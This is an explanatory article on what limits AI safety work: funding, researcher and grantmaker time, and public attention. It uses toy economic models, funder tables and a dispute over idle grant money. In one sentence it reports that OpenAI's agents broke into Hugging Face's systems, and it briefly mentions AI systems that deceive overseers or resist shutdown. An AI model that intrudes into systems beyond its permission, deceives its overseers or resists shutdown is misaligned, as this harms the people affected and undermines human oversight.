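# Funding, public attention and researcher time: finding and easing the bottleneck in AI safety work

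## What AI safety work needs and who supplies it

AI safety work is research, policy work and supporting work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. The harms range from a model helping someone build a weapon to a system its developers can no longer control. The work needs money, public attention and the time of people who can do the research. At any given time, a shortage of one of these tends to limit progress most, so donors, employers and campaigners benefit from knowing which one. The usual answer has changed several times since 2012, and money and attention both grew so fast in 2026 that an answer from 2025 may no longer hold.

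Much of the research concerns alignment, which means keeping an AI system's actions in line with what people want and intend (Singh, 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). Researchers in AI control plan for the possibility that alignment fails, and look for ways to get useful work out of a model that may be acting against its overseers. Other researchers test models for dangerous abilities, or study their internal workings to find out how they arrive at answers. Policy specialists draft laws, advise governments and work out how to check that companies and countries keep to agreements. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours also lists AI security, AI hardware, advocacy and China-related work as separate career paths. AISafety.com's *Map of AI safety v2* sorts the field's organisations into 16 categories.

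NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* (August 2026) describes the people who do this work as a coalition of camps whose priorities sometimes clash. Some researchers ask whether models do what they are supposed to do. Others worry about a system that deceives its overseers or resists shutdown, and some critics regard such worries as a distraction from biased systems and the exploitation of the workers who train them. So a donor and a legislator who both support "AI safety" may have quite different work in mind.

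### Where people do the work

The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, employ their own safety staff. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship (a months-long training programme in which newcomers do research under a mentor), interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found two kinds of safety job in these companies. Research staff try out new ideas, and implementation staff build those ideas into products, where a change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. Nobody can learn the implementation job outside these companies, and they mostly fill it with engineers they already employ.

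AI companies vary greatly in how much effort they put into safety. *AI safety ecosystem research notes* (2026), written by a contractor who spent several weeks that spring cataloguing the field for MATS, concluded that xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek basically had no safety teams.

Nonprofits do much of the work outside AI companies. Redwood Research studies AI control, and Epoch AI publishes data on how fast AI is advancing. New groups keep appearing. Sampura Research, founded by former Google researchers, had raised $6.5 million by August 2026, according to NDTV Profit. It plans to build a "judge" that combines human and AI reviewers and helps companies stop their models from finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

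Universities were involved in AI safety early. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had both just won large academic grants for safety research when 80,000 Hours published *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* in 2015. Academics can choose their own questions and publish what they find, but they don't have the production systems that company staff work on.

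Governments run institutes too. The UK AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, a pooled research fund of more than £27 million. The fund's backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropic funders, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). China's CnAISDA represents the country in international discussions of AI risk and advises the government at home. The *AI safety ecosystem research notes* describe it as a network of existing institutions with no staff and almost no budget.

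Advocacy groups try to change what legislators and voters think. Americans for Responsible Innovation, founded by a former congressman, has 34 employees by the contractor's count and probably spends over $20 million a year. The Center for AI Safety does both research and campaigning, and in November 2026 it gathered more than 1,000 signatures for a statement against Anthropic's conduct.

Field-building and grantmaking support these organisations. Field-building brings people into the field through training, recruitment, events and career advice. Grantmakers find, check and recommend projects for donors to fund.

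Nobody has an exact count of the field, and the contractor's notes show why one is hard to make. One funder appeared in senior positions at four organisations because he had taken advisory roles in groups he supported. Non-Trivial, a programme for young researchers, devotes perhaps 10 to 25% of its effort to AI and the rest to subjects such as climate and global health. Safe Superintelligence, a company whose one stated goal is a safe superintelligence, has raised a reported $8 billion, as Singh notes, but the contractor could find no public output beyond a 217-word manifesto and a link to apply. Counting that company's capital as safety money makes the total several times larger.

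### Money, researcher time and attention

Funding for AI safety mostly pays for salaries and computing. In autumn 2026, the company that runs grant rounds for the Survival and Flourishing Fund was offering software engineers $250,000 to $350,000 a year, according to Manifund's listing. Research teams also have to rent specialised chips by the hour for experiments that involve training a large model or putting many thousands of test questions to it. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), described encouraging its strongest grantees to plan for bigger computing budgets and for salaries that can compete for top staff.

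A few wealthy people supply much of this money. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) highlights Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, which was on course to put more than $1 billion into AI safety in 2026. Tallinn started the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving, and Moskovitz joined him as a second funder in 2026.

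AI companies pay for their own safety teams and for some outside research. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with several foundations and Jaan Tallinn, put over $10 million into a fund for independent safety research that began in late 2023. Company shares may bring in much larger sums. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, and its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Manifund's bulletin puts Coefficient Giving far ahead of every other funder, which contradicts the claim in Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that Anthropic's leadership is already roughly the field's sole funder.

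Suppose a senior researcher, someone who can set a research direction and supervise others without close guidance, works 45 hours a week and spends 15 of them on hiring, grant reports and meetings. If each newcomer needs five hours of the researcher's time for planning, reading and checking, four newcomers take another 20 hours, leaving ten for the researcher's own work. A fifth newcomer would reduce that to five hours, and a sixth would leave none.

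The people MATS Research interviewed said that even where funding exists, each senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before quality drops. Newcomers are plentiful. *A map of work needed to achieve safe AI* cites 1,300 applicants for the 2026 winter fellowship at GovAI, a research centre for AI governance. Fellowships and universities can turn some of those applicants into researchers within months or a few years, but becoming a supervisor takes longer.

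One example of public attention came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly about the risks of increasingly powerful AI. His post spread very widely, and the press covered it. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes Nate Soares's account of what happened next. Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, had arranged to see one member of Congress in Washington. So many others stopped in that the group took a conference room. By his account, at least six members came through, asking how much time was left and what they should do.

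The resignation doesn't fully explain that crowd, because it came two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Attention comes from researchers who resign, journalists, campaigners and failures of AI systems, and most of it is unplanned. The public may also focus on something other than safety. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, voters backed restrictions on data centres or rejected new ones in 44 of the 45 ballot questions with complete counts. But the Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* points out that campaigns against data centres have mostly been about noise, electricity bills and the environment.

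### How each resource brings in the others

Funding pays the people who do the work, and public attention can bring in more money and more people. A news story may reach an engineer who is ready to change jobs, a donor who had never considered the subject, or a legislator who controls a public budget. The crowd around Soares is direct evidence of this effect on legislators. Recruits and donors are harder to trace to a particular story because they usually decide months later and for several reasons.

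More funding doesn't always let an organisation hire the people it needs, though. *Constraints on effective altruism* describes two imaginary organisations with ten staff each. One has $5 million a year and has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable to hire. The other has under $1 million and is turning away good applicants because it can't pay them. A further grant would do little for the first but would help the second a great deal.

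Spending money well also takes people. Somebody has to read a proposal, judge the team behind it and often reshape the plan, or notice that a useful organisation doesn't exist and persuade someone to found it. When a grantmaker has time for a project, the money can move quickly. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

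Money for AI safety goes unspent when funders lack the staff time to grant it. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving in May 2026, estimated that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that hiring one fewer usually leaves that money unspent for another year. The blogger Scott Alexander was not convinced, and named five organisations that he thought could already make good use of an extra $10 million. The reply said that Coefficient Giving lacks the staff to re-examine every grantee every few months, which rather supports the original claim, but it also mentioned good projects that fell below the funder's bar.

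Making use of public attention also takes people. The members of Congress who came to see Soares wanted answers, and someone had to be there to give them. The contractor who catalogued the field makes the same point about economic policy, where a few groups are preparing proposals now so that they are ready when a government asks. Without that preparation, a burst of public interest can pass before anyone uses it.

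### Which resource people have called scarce

People who say which resource is scarce often have a professional interest in the answer. 80,000 Hours advises people on careers, and Coefficient Giving's post about grantmakers was a job advertisement. The earliest judgments are also about effective altruism as a whole, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. AI safety was one of several causes within it.

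- Around 2012, money. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours later recalled, in a conversation that Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020), in *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, published, that few people in the movement had much of it and that an extra $100,000 would have paid four of his organisation's salaries.
- From 2015, people. 80,000 Hours argued that funders wanted to pay for more AI safety research than there were able researchers to do it, and by 2020 Todd had narrowed the shortage to specific skills and to the capacity to train and manage newcomers.
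- In early 2022, not money. Mowshowitz, who helped recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021, had already struggled to find worthy applications, as thezvi (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, recounts, and the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX were now adding large sums.
- After FTX failed in November 2022, money again. In the 2024 round Mowshowitz saw an abundance of worthy causes, and by 2025 many strong applicants were outgrowing what the fund could support.
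- In 2026, senior staff and grantmakers. MATS Research reported a lack of senior researchers who can supervise others, and in September Coefficient Giving named its own staff time as the main obstacle to doing more.

Some people in the field reject the 2026 answer. *The current bottleneck is political will* argues that the world has yet to apply even basic good practice, so a lack of research ideas can't be the bottleneck. On this view, too few policymakers understand the problem well enough to act, and changing that depends partly on public attention. The argument relies heavily on the writer's own meetings with senior policymakers, most of whom fell short of the lowest level of understanding the writer defines.

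## Defining the bottleneck

The bottleneck is the resource whose next unit would add most to progress, given how much there is of everything else. Economists call what that unit adds the resource's marginal value, which can differ enormously from its total or average value. Political will and grantmakers can both be in short supply, so a donor choosing between them has to compare what a little more of each would add.

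### Why a small total proves little

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of published material on hiring, repeats an estimate that 30 to 60 people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers. This small number doesn't by itself establish a shortage. If those people already had more than enough time to read every good proposal, another grantmaker would add nothing. Coefficient Giving's estimate of how much money one new grantmaker would move is more relevant, because it concerns the effect of adding one person. A sceptic could test that estimate by looking for good proposals that nobody had time to read.

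Large totals can also mislead donors. According to the same review, technical research fellowships will turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. The field may still be short of supervisors, and a research group with nobody free to supervise can't use another newcomer.

"One more unit" of each resource should mean an amount of equal cost, because an extra researcher will always add more than an extra dollar. For example, we can compare what another $1 million would do if spent directly on research, on finding and training researchers, or on briefing legislators.

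### Toy model 1: fixed proportions

The figures in both toy models are invented. Suppose a research group has $10 million a year. A senior researcher costs $300,000 and can supervise at most four juniors, who cost $150,000 each, so a full team of five costs $900,000. With eight seniors, the group spends $7.2 million on 40 people and has $2.8 million left over. It can't hire a 33rd junior because no senior has room for one, so a new donation would only add to the unspent balance. If the group found a ninth senior, it could pay for that senior and four more juniors with money it already has.

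| Seniors | Juniors | Total staff | Spent | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 40 | $7.2M | $2.8M |
| 9 | 36 | 45 | $8.1M | $1.9M |
| 10 | 40 | 50 | $9.0M | $1.0M |
| 11 | 44 | 55 | $9.9M | $0.1M |
| 12 | 42 | 54 | $9.9M | $0.1M |

Once three more seniors have joined with their juniors, the group spends $9.9 million and can't afford anyone else, so money is now the limit. If a twelfth senior joined anyway, the group would have to let two juniors go to pay the salary, and it would shrink to 54 people. Another $0.8 million would pay for the whole twelfth team.

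The juniors show that total and marginal value can differ greatly. They are 32 of the original 40 staff and presumably do most of the work, but an additional junior adds no value until a senior arrives.

This result depends on strict assumptions. In the model, a senior can supervise at most four juniors, whereas a real senior could take on a fifth by giving up some research time. The model also assumes that unsupervised juniors produce nothing, that suitable juniors are always available, and that salaries stay the same however hard the group competes for staff. It measures progress by headcount. The most important assumption is that the spare $2.8 million has no other use. A real group could spend it on computing, a recruiter, or training its best juniors to supervise, so an extra dollar would have some value.

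### Toy model 2: inputs that can replace each other

Across a whole field, money and people can partly stand in for each other. A researcher with a bigger computing budget can run more experiments, and a larger team can get by with less equipment. A simple formula for this is

output = √(money × people),

with money in millions of dollars. Doubling both inputs doubles the output, while doubling only one of them raises it by about 41%.

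With $400 million and 1,100 people, output is about 663. One more person would add about 0.30 and one more million dollars about 0.83, so it would take roughly $0.36 million to match the gain from one extra person. In general, another person adds ½√(money ÷ people) and another million dollars adds ½√(people ÷ money). Dividing the first by the second gives money ÷ people, which is the value of an extra person in millions of dollars.

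If the money increases to $1,000 million and the number of people stays at 1,100, the value of one more person goes up to 1,000 ÷ 1,100, or about $0.91 million. Output rises by 58%, but this takes two and a half times as much money.

The bottleneck affects how much a donor should be willing to pay for another researcher. Suppose it costs $0.5 million to find and train one. If the field has $400 million, that money would achieve more if it went directly into research, but if the field has $1,000 million, adding the researcher is a good use of it.

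The formula gives money and people equal weight and treats everyone as interchangeable. It holds the number of people at 1,100 while the money grows, so the extra money has to pay for things like computing, although in practice most AI safety funding pays for salaries. It also implies that every extra dollar would still add something even if those 1,100 people already had $100 billion, which is hard to believe.

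"Bottleneck" has a looser meaning here than in a factory. If every part in a factory has to pass through every machine, speeding up any machine but the slowest achieves nothing, whereas in this model every input always helps. Donors can also move money from research into training whenever training looks better, which is a good reply to the claim that money is useless to the field as a whole. If they do that well, the marginal values should end up close together. But donors can move money within weeks, while training a supervisor takes years, so a large gap between those values can last long after everyone has noticed it.

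A single research group planning its next year is usually closer to fixed proportions. The formula with substitution is a better guide to a whole field over several years, when people have time to change how they work.

### What "talent constrained" means

People in effective altruism usually describe a shortage of people with the phrase "talent constrained". 80,000 Hours did much to spread the idea with its 2015 article on talent gaps, and later added a notice that the article could mislead readers who hadn't seen the organisation's clarifications. Benjamin Todd's *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* (2018) gives those clarifications as a list of nine misconceptions.

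Todd's main correction was that fields lack people with specific skills and hardly ever lack talent in general. For AI, he named machine-learning researchers who could do field-defining work and also understood the safety problem, and people who could run operations at a nonprofit with fewer than 50 staff. He also named researchers who could bring order to unstructured policy questions, and people with the expertise and standing to take influential government jobs. A very talented person may match none of these descriptions.

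A high rejection rate is weak evidence against a staff shortage, because an organisation can badly need staff and still reject most applicants. As Todd pointed out for 80,000 Hours, a typical application process accepts 1 to 10% of applicants. An employer three times as keen to hire would accept 3 to 30%, which still leaves most applicants without a job.

Todd suggested that people ask which specific bottleneck a field faces, and 80,000 Hours offered eight kinds to choose from:

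- funding
- insights, meaning new ideas about how to solve the problem
- awareness and support, which depends on how many people care and how influential they are
- political capital, the political power available for the issue
- coordination among the people and organisations already involved
- community building, or finding others who want to work on the issue
- logistics and operations, which determine whether a programme can run at scale
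- leadership and management, which turn existing resources into plans and carry them out

Public attention raises awareness directly but builds political capital only indirectly. Many voters may worry about AI while no legislator is willing to use any influence on a bill. Someone who says that "attention" is the bottleneck should say whether awareness or political capital is missing.

An organisation can have enough money and people and still be unable to grow, because nobody has time to manage new staff or because its plan isn't clear enough to hire for. Several organisations told 80,000 Hours in 2018 that they were in this position. *80 000 hours says we need more people*, a forum post, asks why organisations with money stay small if people are so badly needed. These limits are one answer, and the post raises the possibility that extra staff may also bring too many meetings and too much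 reviewing.

An organisation can also lack both. Todd's example was an organisation with a simple plan that needs little management but a lot of expensive staff with a rare skill. The toy research group lacks both if it has eleven seniors and no twelfth is looking for a job. To add a full team, it needs another senior and another $0.8 million, and neither helps without the other.

### Why not simply pay more?

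When employers say they have money but can't find staff, an economist would ask what they are offering. Naik (2014), in *On the concept of "talent-constrained" organizations*, raised this question about organisations that claimed to be short of talent. He called an organisation talent constrained if it would rather have one outstanding hire than enough extra money to pay several people at its current salaries. This raises the question of why such an organisation doesn't offer that much to the person it wants to hire.

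Naik considered several possible answers. The organisation might not have the cash, since being willing to forgo a hypothetical donation doesn't give it money to spend. Perhaps nobody has the necessary ability. Managers might believe that committed people should accept low pay, or fear that unequal salaries would damage morale, and donors might object to paying a charity's staff so well. He was not convinced that suitable people are missing, because the best candidates may never apply to an employer known for modest salaries. *Have You Tried Hiring People?* makes the same complaint about effective altruism more bluntly, arguing that a movement with $46 billion should raise its salaries until enough qualified people apply.

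Todd replied in 2018 that people who don't care much about money won't move for more of it. Todd also argued that raising pay to attract one person can be expensive, because fairness may require giving existing staff the same raise. If an organisation with ten equally paid staff raises salaries by 10% to attract an eleventh, the ten raises add up to a whole extra salary, so the new hire effectively costs about twice what each of the others used to earn.

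The group with $10 million and eight seniors can afford this at first. To get a ninth senior, it could pay all nine about $511,000 and still cover their 36 juniors. With ten seniors, the most it could pay each of them is $400,000, and with eleven it's about $309,000, hardly more than the original salary. Naik's challenge is therefore strong when an employer has a large unspent balance, and much weaker when the budget is nearly full. Raising salaries also has a limit that no single employer would notice, because if the number of capable seniors is fixed for now, a higher salary at one group draws them away from another.

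*A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* agrees with Naik and builds pay into the definition. An organisation counts as talent constrained only if it offers competitive pay and still can't hire the people it needs reasonably easily. An employer looking for a world-class researcher at $50,000 a year would not count. In the framework's diagnostic flowchart, an employer whose pay already competes with what companies offer probably has a recruiting problem and should put more into recruitment. If it has no money for that, the real problem is funding. The post concludes that a lack of money often causes the lack of people.

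The word "competitive" is ambiguous because a salary can be compared with either nonprofit or company pay. In one of the post's examples, an employer offers $100,000 to a candidate who could earn $75,000 at another nonprofit or $150,000 at a company. The offer is generous compared with the other nonprofit's salary but a third below the company's. In AI safety research, the gap between nonprofit and company pay can be very wide because AI companies compete for the same people.

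Under Todd's own working definition, an organisation is talent constrained when someone who could fill an important job there would typically help it more by taking the job than by "earning to give" (taking well-paid work in order to donate). Todd noted a flaw in a footnote, which some invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose one organisation needs a chief operating officer and another needs a community organiser, and each hire would be worth $300,000 a year to the employer. The operating officer could donate $400,000 a year from a career in business, and the organiser could donate $20,000. Only the second organisation counts as talent constrained, although both hires would be equally valuable.

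These definitions can classify the same employer differently. *Constraints on effective altruism* treats an imaginary organisation that has money but can't find staff as the typical talent-constrained case. Under Naik's definition, the classification depends on how much money the organisation would give up for the right person; under the pay-based definition, on the salary it advertises; and under Todd's, on what that person could earn elsewhere. Asking about pay is the best place for a donor to start, because it helps to separate vacancies that a grant could fill from those it couldn't.

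### One organisation, one kind of work or the whole field

A shortage in one organisation may not exist in the field around it. Suppose the group with $10 million and eight seniors has a neighbour with $7.2 million and eleven seniors who would like to work there. The neighbour can pay for only eight full teams, so three seniors have no job. Together the two groups employ 80 people. They also have 19 seniors and $17.2 million, which is almost exactly what 19 full teams would cost, so there is no shortage in the totals. If the three unemployed seniors joined the group with spare money, the two groups would employ 95 people. The groups lack coordination, and fixing that would be cheaper than a larger donation or a new training course.

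The bottleneck also differs between kinds of work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that technical research is short of supervisors, while operations lacks senior managers who know the field. In policy, limited evidence points to a need for experienced political operators and for people who understand both the technology and government. A policy donor would want these details, which the general claim that "AI safety needs people" leaves out. The review's author had been in the field for only four months and relied heavily on a few organisations that publish a lot, so the specific shortages are less certain than the general point that needs differ.

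Comparisons between whole causes are broader still. 80,000 Hours judged in 2018 that the shortage of money was much worse in global health than in work on global catastrophic risks. That comparison could be useful to a donor who supports several causes, but it's little help in choosing between two AI safety organisations.

### This year or ten years from now

When employers report a shortage, they usually mean one over the next year or so. But a choice of what to study will matter for 5 to 20 years, as 80,000 Hours pointed out, and the shortage may change in that time. In 2018, some jobs that had been hard to fill a couple of years earlier were attracting so many good applicants that employers couldn't tell the best ones apart.

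The toy research group's bottleneck could move without any outside help. If one in eight of its 32 juniors learned to supervise within three years, and nobody left, it would have twelve seniors. If its budget stayed at $10 million, money would then be the bottleneck. A donor who had meanwhile paid for a course to produce even more seniors would have eased a shortage that no longer limited the group.

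*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) describes a much larger reversal of this kind, in a scenario based on the money that might reach AI safety from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders. In the scenario, the field goes from being short of people and organisations in 2028 to being short of money in 2035. Funding available for the year jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, but the field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion of it. About $20 billion accumulates unspent by the end of 2032. Capacity catches up in 2033, and by 2035 the field could use $14.86 billion a year, more than twice what is available.

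Chuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast. It depends almost entirely on when two groups of shareholders can sell and how much they then give. His figure for what the field can use in 2028 looks low, since Coefficient Giving alone was on course to grant more than that in 2026, though he may be counting a narrower range of work. The dates are unreliable, but the order of events is more plausible, because money from a share sale can arrive all at once and organisations need years to grow.

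### Checks to run

1. Write down whose bottleneck it is and by when the help has to take effect. "Technical research groups in London, within 18 months" is specific enough to investigate.
2. Describe the missing resource as exactly as a job advertisement or a budget line would. If the answer is still "talent" or "awareness", go back and ask what the person would do, or who needs to become aware of what.
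3. Look for unspent money and unfilled jobs. If an organisation has both, find out what it offers and what its preferred candidates could earn elsewhere, then work out the cost of a raise, including raises for existing staff.
4. Ask who would supervise or manage the next person hired. If nobody could, the organisation needs a manager or a clearer plan before it needs more staff.
5. Find out whether another organisation already has the missing resource and can't use it. An introduction costs much less than a training programme.
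6. Compare what the same sum would add if it went to each candidate for the bottleneck, counting the cost and delay of finding and training people.
7. Estimate how much the organisation or field can absorb before something else runs short. For the toy research group the answer was three seniors, and a donor who paid to train ten would have wasted most of the money.

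## Counting the money and finding what holds it up

Before asking whether money limits AI safety work, a donor needs to know roughly how much money there is. Manifund, which runs a website where anyone can post a funding proposal, lists 13 funders with its best guess of what each gives. Its November 2026 figures total about $566 million for 2025 and $1,852 million for 2026.

| Funder | 2025 ($M) | Expected 2026 ($M) | Staff | Basis of the 2026 figure |
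|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 75 | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 3 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 18 | Target in hiring material since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 11 | Upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 | 12 | Target; over $60M raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | 10 | Recommendations from September |
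| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 2 | Forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | 1 | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 2 | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | 1 | Grants to 1 November, scaled to a year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | 10 | 2 | A pledge spread over several years |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | 2 | Grants to 1 November, scaled to a year |
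| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | 1 | Mostly its predecessor's leftover money |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | **140** | |

The staff column is an estimate of how many people at each funder work on AI safety grants. The Coefficient Giving figure includes a share of its operations and communications staff.

Some of these funders are new to the field or little known outside it. Longview advises wealthy donors and mostly moves money by recommending grants to them. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit, and Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors to support work in Asia and Europe. A former BlackRock manager runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which looks for urgent funding gaps. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, mainly supports academics. BlueDot Impact trains newcomers and only began making grants at scale in 2026. Jan Beckers, a German investor,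 launched the GTR fund in September 2026 with a pledge of €50 million over three to seven years.

### Errors in the total

Adding up what funders give counts a dollar twice if it passes from one listed funder to another. Coefficient Giving awarded BlueDot $25.6 million over three years in 2025, so some of BlueDot's grants may be Coefficient Giving's money. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had made $2.77 million of grants through its Manifund account by 1 November, and Manifund reports only $7.05 million in donations for the same ten months. Counting grants only when they reach the people who do the work would avoid this problem. The effect here is small, because removing BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund altogether would lower the 2026 total by $23 million, or 1.2%. Overlaps between the big advisers could be larger, since Longview and Coefficient Giving both advise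 other donors and could both count the same gift.

Timing is a bigger problem. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. A list of commitments would show at least $138 million for 2026, but the two organisations would receive only about $58 million a year if the payments are even. While giving grows this fast, commitments will be much larger than what organisations spend. The gap was wider at the OpenAI Foundation, which by late September had approved over $750 million in grants across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, according to press coverage that Manifund cites.

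Public databases also miss grants. The $409 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025 combines two of its funds, one for AI ($324.3 million) and one for catastrophic risks more broadly ($85.0 million). Coefficient Giving said in September 2026 that it had committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and field-building alone, which is more than the database shows for the whole AI fund. The $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, isn't in the database. Totals for past years also change. The broader fund's 2025 figure fell by $12 million within two weeks in September 2026.

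Coefficient Giving's own figures are therefore a better guide to growth, because they cover the same kinds of work each year. It committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its biosecurity commitments are counted separately and came to more than $150 million for 2026 by September.

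Many of the 2026 figures are targets, ceilings or estimates. These include the entries for the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis, which make up $650 million, or 35%, of the total. If the OpenAI Foundation gives only the $130 million it was finalising in June, Astralis stops at the $60 million it had raised by August, and Longview and Macroscopic repeat their 2025 giving, the total falls to $1.482 billion. So $1.5 billion to $1.9 billion is a reasonable range for what these 13 funders will commit in 2026.

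That range leaves out company and government spending, including safety staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the budgets of government institutes. Nvidia has promised computing worth $250 million over five years for safety and security research in the UK. At $50 million a year, that would be the seventh-largest entry in the table. Company teams would probably add the most. If each safety employee cost $1 million in pay, computing and overheads (an invented figure), every 100 of them would add $100 million to the total. Anyone who includes these teams has to decide who counts as safety staff, and that decision could easily change the total by more than all the small funders combined.

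### One funder's share

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the listed money in 2025 and 54% in 2026. Under the pessimistic assumptions, its 2026 share would be 67%. The drop is uncertain because it depends on whether a few other large funders reach their targets.

Funding is slightly more concentrated than the list of funders suggests. Dustin Moskovitz, who with his wife is Coefficient Giving's main funder, is also paying for $29.03 million of the $63.13 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. He also offered about $5 million for Lightcone Commons' first round. But different people choose the grants in those rounds, so an applicant Coefficient Giving turned down can still get a fresh judgment there.

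Most of the money is also hard to apply for, so a newcomer can find funding scarce even in a year when the largest funders can't spend their money fast enough. According to Manifund, only six of the 13 funders take general applications: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, GTR, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund. Together they expect to give $142 million in 2026, less than 8% of the total. Coefficient Giving takes applications for particular kinds of work but finds most of its grants through its own research, and Macroscopic doesn't answer most unsolicited proposals.

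### Dollars per grantmaker

A quick count in March 2026 produced an estimate of 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide. If that number had stayed the same, each would be responsible for an average of $31 million to $62 million of the 2026 total. The average is $13 million with Manifund's count of 140 staff, which includes some of the people who support grantmakers. The lower count covers only people who investigate and recommend grants.

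Coefficient Giving's estimate that a new grantmaker would move over $30 million in their first year looks a little high against these averages. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of its grantmaking teams, made that estimate in the May recruitment post and added that the sum might exceed $100 million. Coefficient Giving has 43 grant staff on AI-focused teams, so $1 billion comes to about $23 million each, less than the estimate for a new hire. The two figures may still be compatible, because some of the 43 manage others and grantmakers also advise outside donors.

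A high figure per person doesn't prove a shortage either, because a funder can raise it by making larger grants. In a given year,

money moved = grantmakers × grants per grantmaker × average grant.

The average AI grant in Coefficient Giving's public database rose from $1.7 million in 2025 to $3.2 million in 2026. At the 2026 average, giving away $1 billion takes about 310 grants. With BlueDot's smallest grants, which average $3,000, it would take more than 300,000. So a funder with few staff will tend to make large grants to organisations it already knows, even if some small ones would do more good per dollar.

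### The dispute over idle money

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser supported his claim that each missing hire leaves millions idle for a year by saying that Coefficient Giving often hired fewer people than it had planned. He wrote that some grantmakers assess proposals and renewals, while others look for something the field lacks, find a founder and help start an organisation, which takes far more staff time per dollar. Coefficient Giving had closed one of its calls for proposals so that staff could do more of this "active" grantmaking.

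Scott Alexander named Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell as counterexamples, and thought each could use another $10 million well. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people (sometimes including him) to study applications for a month or two and then moves millions of dollars on their advice. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do the same, and if judging grants is too hard for temporary evaluators, the Fund is doing harm and should stop. He couldn't see how it could be true at once that the Fund's grants are useful, that grantmakers are so scarce, and that these five organisations still aren't fully funded.

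Muehlhauser didn't discuss the five organisations individually, but he gave four reasons why a good grantee might still want money:

- It may want a wider range of funders, and money from other sources is scarcer than Coefficient Giving's.
- Its extra projects may be useful but fall below Coefficient Giving's bar.
- It may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, when staff have no time to look again.
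- It may be waiting in the queue for renewal or expansion.

Only the last two are shortages of grantmakers. A grantee that wants other funders needs those funders to exist, and a project below the bar would stay unfunded no matter how many people Coefficient Giving hired. Another commenter, Julia Wise, said that almost all of the five organisations had received Coefficient Giving money, most of them within the previous year. Alexander's examples therefore don't refute the claim, but they show that an unfilled budget is poor evidence for it unless someone checks why the money is missing.

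His comparison with temporary evaluators is stronger. Twelve part-time recommenders advised on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $63.13 million in 2026, or about $5.3 million each. If each did two full months of work, they moved money at a rate of about $32 million per person per year, which is close to what Muehlhauser expects from a new full-time hire. The calculation ignores the fund's own staff, but it suggests that temporary evaluators can get through applications about as fast as a full-time hire. Muehlhauser replied that the evaluators do little besides assess applications, while most of the staff time he hoped to gain would go to strategy and starting new organisations. He also knew of private information that made him doubt some of the fund's grants. A third commenter, Larks, suggested that he tell the fund which of his four reasons applied to each applicant, which would cost far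 less than a new hire.

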